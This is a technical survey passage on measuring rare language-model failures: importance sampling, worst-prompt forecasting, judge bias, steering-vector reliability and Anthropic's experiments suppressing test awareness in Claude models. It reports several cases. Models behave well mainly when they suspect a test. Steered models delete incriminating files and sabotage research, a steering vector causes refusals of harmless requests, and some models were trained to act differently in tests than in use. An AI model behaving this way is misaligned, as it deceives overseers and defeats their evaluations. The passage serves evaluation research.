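One answer per prompt gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it doesn't reveal which prompts can fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request from the same model at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The results from repeated sampling are sensitive to errors by the judge that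 labels answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 on average would flag about 63% of the requests even if no answer were harmful.

Sampling that much takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer the model towards harmful answers, sample from the steered version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. Suppose the steered version gives harmful answers half the time, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original. Of 500 samples, 250 are harmful, each counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

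The method keeps these weights manageable over long answers by steering only the opening tokens and letting the original model write the rest. For those later tokens the two probabilities are equal, so the weight stops changing. On the harmful requests and on tests of flattery and hallucination, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The original model could also be one at c = 1.5.

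The result is an estimate without a guaranteed bound. If the steered version almost never produces a kind of harmful answer that the original produces, a finite sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

Even an accurate estimate of the risk of a harmful answer to one prompt is a poor guide to the risk for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without designing the rewordings as attacks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

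### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. They do this using p, the probability that the model's answer to a given test prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Most values of p are tiny, but the largest show how close the model comes to failing.

They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the share of prompts that score above any given value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share is often close to a straight line:

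log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The line's parameters, a and b, are fitted to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ then gives a forecast of the highest score among n prompts. In terms of p, the line means that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

In the following invented example, the tester gets the first two rows from 1,000 test prompts and the remaining rows from the line. The last column shows the forecast if the value for the worst prompt in 1,000 had been ten times lower.

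| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | With a lower second value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 6% |

No prompt in this test had more than a one in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, but the forecast is that a million prompts would likely include one with a 32% chance. This forecast depends heavily on a few of the highest scores.

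Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of 10 of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 prompts, they did so 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

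A smaller and more realistic experiment used answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

With this method, the developer runs the model at the value of c it will have in use, so there is no need to extrapolate in c. The developer still has to extrapolate in the number of prompts, by extending a fitted line past the data. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and only for prompts from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody can check that in advance.

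Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast assumes both that the tail stays straight up to the scale of deployment and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will produce the highest scores. The second assumption fails easily. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million prompts in use would contain about 100. The line fitted to the test scores would then describe only the ordinary prompts, even if it fit them well.

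The forecast was tested on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. The score was the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for the worst prompt in all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had used a model with standard instructions to generate their prompts for each substance, which probably made those prompts more uniform than what real users write. The results on real prompts therefore deserve more weight in a safety decision.

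Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make it easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. On new prompts in an artificial game where users try to extract a password, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training, applied to the toxic prompts, reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. The training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so it is mainly useful to a developer who has to make many forecasts. It can also teach the model to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by failing later in the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked full replies in the password game and found no leaks.

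### What recent certificates bound

Several recent methods for certifying language models differ in what they certify. *Lumos* (2025) certifies a system over a stated distribution of prompts. A typical claim is that replies to prompts designed to elicit harm are safe with probability at least 0.99. The tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the safe replies and computes a confidence interval, much as in the clean-test calculation above. This is the kind of claim a developer needs about a model in use, provided the stated distribution resembles real traffic.

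*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* presents a new algorithm for computing a lower bound on the probability that a fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. The algorithm treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. It uses a difference-of-means vector to find the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, explores those, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability is guaranteed to be at least this total, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it. The bound still holds if the vector is poor, but it is weaker.

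One experiment with Phi-4 was limited to 1,000 generated tokens, enough for about a dozen ordinary answers. Sampling found no harmful answers, which gave an upper bound of 26% on the probability of one, while the tree search gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion.

*BEAVER* calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt meets a specification. The user sets a minimum acceptable probability. The tool certifies the prompt as safe if the lower bound reaches that minimum, labels it risky if the upper bound falls below it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. It may leave unresolved any answer whose probability is below a chosen cutoff, so it probably works best for short answers. If each token has a probability of 80%, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so almost every long answer could fall below a practical cutoff.

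With all of these methods, the developer has to repeat the analysis for each coefficient, and even the sampling temperature affects the results. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

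## Whether the judges and warning signals still work

When developers test an extrapolated model, another model usually judges the answers. That judge's verdicts have been checked against people's opinions of ordinary answers, but extrapolation changes the answers and can exaggerate the features that mislead the judge.

### Gains that come from the judge

When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the open model InternLM2 20B, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 10.1 points. The length-corrected win rate, which estimates how often the GPT-4 judge would have preferred the model's answers if both answers had been equally long, rose by only 2.4 points. The table shows gains in percentage points for some of the twelve models.

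| Model | Raw gain | Length-corrected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Length accounts for about half of the average gain, but the share is only 5% for one model and 80% for another, so a developer can't correct for length by subtracting the same percentage from every model's gain. Correcting for length also changes which model looks best. After extrapolation, InternLM2 20B has the highest raw win rate of the twelve models, at 46.2%, but its length-corrected win rate is 27.2%, well behind a Llama 3 model at 37.8%.

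The corrected measure's ranking of models has a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But those models were released for ordinary use, and a judge that ranks them correctly can still misjudge how much one model changes as c rises. The correction also adjusts only for length, and extrapolation could amplify other features that raise a judge's scores, such as headings or a confident tone.

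Some judges also score a text differently depending on who they think wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models give a transcript a higher score when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

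A judge's error rate can also depend on the steering strength. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) steered Mistral 7B towards refusing harmful requests. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and used a small language model to settle unclear cases. They then had GPT-4o-mini score the same answers.

| | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by GPT-4o-mini |
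|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 12% | 52% |
| Steered at c = 5 | 62% | 88% |

Azizi and colleagues read the answers and sided with GPT-4o-mini. The unsteered model often refused by calling a request illegal and unethical, without using any phrase on the keyword list. If GPT-4o-mini was always right and the keyword method raised no false alarms, the keyword method found 23% of refusals before steering and 70% after. Steering apparently changed how the model worded its refusals as well as how often it refused, which inflated the measured improvement from 36 points to 50.

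### Answers too garbled to judge

Strong steering produces some text that is too incoherent to judge as harmful or harmless. Testers often discard this text, which can raise or lower the failure rate. With the insecure-code vector at c = 3, discarding incoherent answers raises the harmful share from 13% to 63%.

The following invented example shows the opposite effect. At c = 0, a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 500 short requests and 18% of 500 long ones, or 10% overall. The table shows its answers at c = 3.

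| | Short requests | Long requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and harmful | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Coherent and harmless | 490 | 82 | 572 |
| Garbled | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Among coherent answers, the harmful share is still 2% for short requests and 18% for long ones. If the tester discards the garbled answers, the overall rate is 28 out of 600, or 4.7%. The rate of harm appears to have halved only because steering garbled most of the answers to long requests, which removed them from the count.

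Keeping every answer in the denominator gives 2.8%, which is how often users would receive harmful answers. Counting garbled answers as failures gives 42.8%, which is closer to what a customer would care about. A tester should therefore publish all three counts. To find out whether steering made the model's coherent answers safer, the tester can compare the two settings on only the requests that got coherent answers at both. In this example, the harmful rate on those requests would be about 4.7% at each setting.

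### Correcting a judge with human labels

If a judge makes mistakes, the tester can measure them on a random sample of answers that people have also labelled, and correct the result. Writing 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 answers from a model at c = 1.5 and flags 6% of them as harmful. People and the judge then both label another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same model at the same setting. Both flag 27 of these, only the people flag 18 more, and only the judge flags 3 more. The people flag 45 in total (9%) and the judge flags 30 (6%), so the correction is 3 percentage points.

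| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6% | 5.5% to 6.5% |
| 500 human labels alone | 9% | 6.5% to 11.5% |
| Judge with correction | 9% | 7.2% to 10.8% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong number, and running the judge on more answers would narrow it without correcting the error. The corrected interval is narrower than the one from human labels alone because people and the judge usually agree, so the differences between their labels vary less than the labels themselves. In this example, combining the judge with 500 human labels gives an estimate as precise as about 930 human labels would give alone.

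The human labels have to come from the setting under test. On the unsteered Mistral model (c = 0), the keyword method found a refusal rate 40 points lower than GPT-4o-mini did. At c = 5 the gap was 26 points, so adding 40 points to the keyword result there would give a refusal rate of 102%.

The correction also helps little with rare failures. If the judge flags nothing and people find nothing harmful in 500 randomly chosen answers, the judge could still be missing failures in up to 0.6% of answers. The 500 human labels would give the same bound without the judge. A claim that fewer than one answer in a million fails therefore depends almost entirely on trusting the judge.

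### Signals that need no labels

Some measurements don't require anyone to read the answers. A developer can measure the altered model's loss on ordinary text or its KL divergence from the original model. For steering, the developer can also measure how far the activations have moved from their normal range.

The developer has to run the altered model to measure its loss or KL divergence. A warning from the steering vector's training data would be more useful, because it would be available before anyone steered the model. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested two such predictors.

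One of them is directional agreement, the average cosine of the angle between the steering vector v and each training pair's difference in activations. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if they mostly cancel out. The other predictor is the discriminability index, which measures how well v separates the two groups of examples:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along v, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations.

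Braun used Llama 2 7B and the same 36 datasets as the shorter paper by Braun and colleagues, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 separate questions. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions in datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′, and these correlations were statistically significant. On the six datasets that steered best, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on how Braun worded the training prompts, compared with about half on the six that steered worst.

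The vectors' lengths show the same pattern. In the datasets that steered best, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as v, while in the worst it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the average cosine would be the inverse of this ratio, about 0.5 for the best datasets and below 0.25 for the worst.

Another of Braun's experiments makes agreement look less useful as a general warning. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, vectors built from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector built from all 500. But the vectors steered no more reliably. A developer could raise the agreement score just by rewording the training prompts, and a threshold that worked for one style of prompt would be wrong for another.

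Braun tested the vectors on new questions but not on new behaviours. A proper forecast would fix a threshold on some datasets and use it to predict which of the others would steer badly. Braun also tried only strengths from c = −1.5 to 1.5, so the results concern reliability near the fitted range and do not show where text collapses. In Yap's 35-billion-parameter model, how well a vector separated its training examples did not predict what happened at higher strengths.

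### Curvature

Azizi and colleagues look for the cause of unreliable steering in how sharply a model responds to small changes in the vector. They choose a target token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. L(v) is the average of −log p for that token at the start of the answer when the model runs with v added. For a small change δ to the vector,

L(v + δ) ≈ L(v) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

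Here g is the slope of the loss and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which Azizi and colleagues call the steering Hessian. If δ has length 1, δᵀHδ is the curvature in the direction of δ. They use "sharp" for the directions with the greatest curvature, positive or negative. A small step in a sharp direction can change the output a lot, and they argue that the change varies erratically from prompt to prompt.

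Estimating these directions took 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card. The tests covered four behaviours at three layers in each of three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), or 36 settings in all. Across these settings, the greatest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

The 15 sharpest directions contained only 1% to 5% of each steering vector's squared length. Removing 5% shortens a vector by 2.5% and turns it by 13 degrees. Azizi and colleagues tested the original vectors against cleaned ones, which had these directions removed, on free writing at c = 3 or c = 5. The cleaned vector did better in all 25 comparisons. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector was meant to strengthen refusal but cut this rate to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned one raised it to 88–98%.

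These refusal rates come from the keyword method, so their exact values are uncertain. The cleaned vector also did better in a separate check with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At c = 2, the original vector made Qwen flatly refuse 53% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 6% for the cleaned one.

This is good evidence for removing the sharp part of a vector, but much weaker evidence that curvature predicts failure. Azizi and colleagues report that steering with the sharp part alone, rescaled to full length, moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way. They count an input as wrong if the target token ends up less likely than its opposite, even if steering made the target more likely than before. By the same measure, random directions had rates of 60% to 86% in most settings. The rate for the sharp part was 86% or lower in 19 of the 36 settings, so it may have been no worse than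 a random direction in those settings.

They also propose the sharp share of a vector's squared length as a safety check. They compared a standard steering vector with another team's refusal vector on two models, and on both the other team's vector had the lower sharp share and produced more refusals. But its share on Llama (1.30%) was higher than the standard vector's share on Qwen (0.98%), so no single threshold would have separated the two stronger vectors from the two weaker ones. Elsewhere, the paper gives a share of 4.61% for what appears to be the same Qwen layer and behaviour.

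As in Braun's thesis, the test used new prompts but no new behaviours. Azizi and colleagues also measured curvature only at c = 1, which does not establish which directions are sharp at c = 5. They argue that all curvatures grow with c², so the ratio between them is the same at every strength. But the c² in their formula multiplies derivatives taken at the steered activation h + cv, and those derivatives can also change with c. The variance score for merges can more reasonably be called a forecast, because Lee and colleagues fixed its threshold before testing 14 new merges.

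### Why fluent errors get through

These signals detect broken text much better than they detect fluent answers that exploit a flawed reward. On Llama at c = 3, Azizi and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 19 per token between the steered and unsteered models. If they averaged over the steered model's own tokens, a typical token was roughly 180 million times as likely with steering as without it. A limit of 0.1, the one used in the *SteeringSafety* experiments, would reject this setting.

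With best-of-n sampling against a reward model, by contrast, choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL divergence of at most 10 for the whole response. For a 200-token answer, that is at most 0.05 per token, which is within the same limit. The reference model itself wrote the tornado answer to Gao and colleagues' riddle, so the answer's fluency, its probability and the model's activations need not have been unusual. Only someone who understood the riddle could tell that the answer was wrong.

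The same signals also raise false alarms. If a developer steers a model to answer in French, almost every token becomes very unlikely under the original model, although the answers may be just as good. Loss and KL divergence measure how much a model has changed, not whether it has got worse. They are an easy way to reject settings at which the text becomes incoherent, but a developer still needs answer keys or fresh labels before accepting a setting.

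### Extrapolated models as test instruments

Developers also deliberately push models beyond the settings they were trained or tuned at, to learn about the version they intend to release. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports laboratories publish about their models' abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two such experiments.

In one of them, Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one, Claude Sonnet 4. It combined the two models' scores for each next token as Liu and colleagues did, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference model. At c = 2, the model said more often that it was being tested, and often earlier in its answer. It was also blunter, and sometimes told users who had a fact wrong that it would offer them a reality check. Anthropic suggests that developers could make a model rude if they take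 measures against flattery too far.

This method can expose a tendency too rare to appear in ordinary samples, like token C in the three-token example. But the amplified model shows only which way the odds moved between two versions, not how often the released model behaves that way.

Anthropic's other experiment tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved in those cases. Its good behaviour might therefore not carry over to real use.

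Anthropic collected 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. Anthropic steered against one vector at a time, applying it at every token with a negative c.

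The main test used 100 scenarios that gave the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, such as deleting evidence against itself. The table includes two other tests and compares the results with Claude Sonnet 4's.

| Test | Said it was a test | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on vector | about 11% |
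| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random features on the tempting scenarios. The model mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model. The control was imperfect because the random features had the same length as the ten awareness features but not the four vectors made from prompts. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts, as the curvature measurements show. Controls with the same KL divergence from the unsteered model would be a closer match.

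The size of the effect is also uncertain. With eight cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.5% to 15%, and the highest of 14 results tends to be an overestimate. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial, looking for the largest visible effect without serious damage to the text, and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. It says that better methods for choosing the strength and measuring the damage would increase confidence in such experiments.

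Anthropic repeated the test in longer conversations, where another model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. It had to use weaker steering to keep the text coherent. Suppressing some of the vectors again led to more worrying behaviour than random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

### Later models

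Claude Haiku 4.5 also recognised many of its tests as tests. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from its system card in which Anthropic says it withheld the full results of one group of scenarios because it did not trust those results to represent behaviour in real situations.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppression again made Claude Opus 4.5 mention testing less often but hardly changed its rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled these tests, but stopped doing so for Opus 4.5. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 therefore relied less on the thought of being tested to remind it to behave well. Some results in the Opus 4.5 card covered fewer than 100 answers, and Hua wonders whether the missing ones were too incoherent to count. If so, the figures have the same problem as the invented example with long requests.

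*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested again increased misbehaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that it could largely distinguish tests from real use by the model's internal activations, though it had seen only modest effects on behaviour. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

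### What a steered model shows about the unsteered one

To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed a situation was real, Anthropic subtracted a vector from its activations and measured how often it misbehaved. The estimate is accurate only if the subtraction removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested and changes nothing else that affects how often it misbehaves.

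The measured rate could be too low, because a model can stop mentioning tests and still recognise them. If suppression removed the suspicion in only half of the transcripts, a measured rate of 8% would mean a rate of 16% where it worked. Hua recommends steering until the model no longer mentions tests at all, possibly at several layers at once. Another commenter replies that this might just make the model less willing to say controversial things, while the suspicion still influences what it does.

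The measured rate could also be too high. If a vector represents both suspicion and ethical caution, subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the paired prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct, but does not rule it out. Steering might also impair the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which Anthropic says is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios.

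Anthropic therefore looked for a link without steering. It had an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, answer each of the 100 tempting scenarios ten times. Among answers that did not mention testing, four of the awareness features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that awareness influences normal behaviour, but the link was too weak to explain most of the difference between good and bad answers.

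Hua's team tested the method on models they had trained to behave one way in tests and another way in use, so they knew which behaviour it should bring out. When they steered the models during tests, the models behaved as they had been trained to behave in use. So the technique can work, at least when researchers created the difference themselves. A difference that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to isolate.

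A rise in misbehaviour is more informative than no change. The rise in Sonnet 4.5 shows that a small, targeted disturbance was enough to produce actions that had not appeared in 100 ordinary tests, which is a good reason to build more realistic tests. The lack of change in Opus 4.5 could mean that its good behaviour doesn't depend on suspecting that it is being tested, or that steering failed to remove the suspicion.

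One way to separate these explanations is to subtract the same vector when the model has little suspicion that it is being tested. If misbehaviour rises by the same amount, the vector must have some effect besides removing suspicion. The financial-crimes test comes close to this control, because the unsteered model mentioned testing in only 10% of cases, and suppression produced no misbehaviour. That counts against these vectors making the model misbehave in general. But those scenarios also differed from the others in content, so a better control would use real requests from ordinary users.
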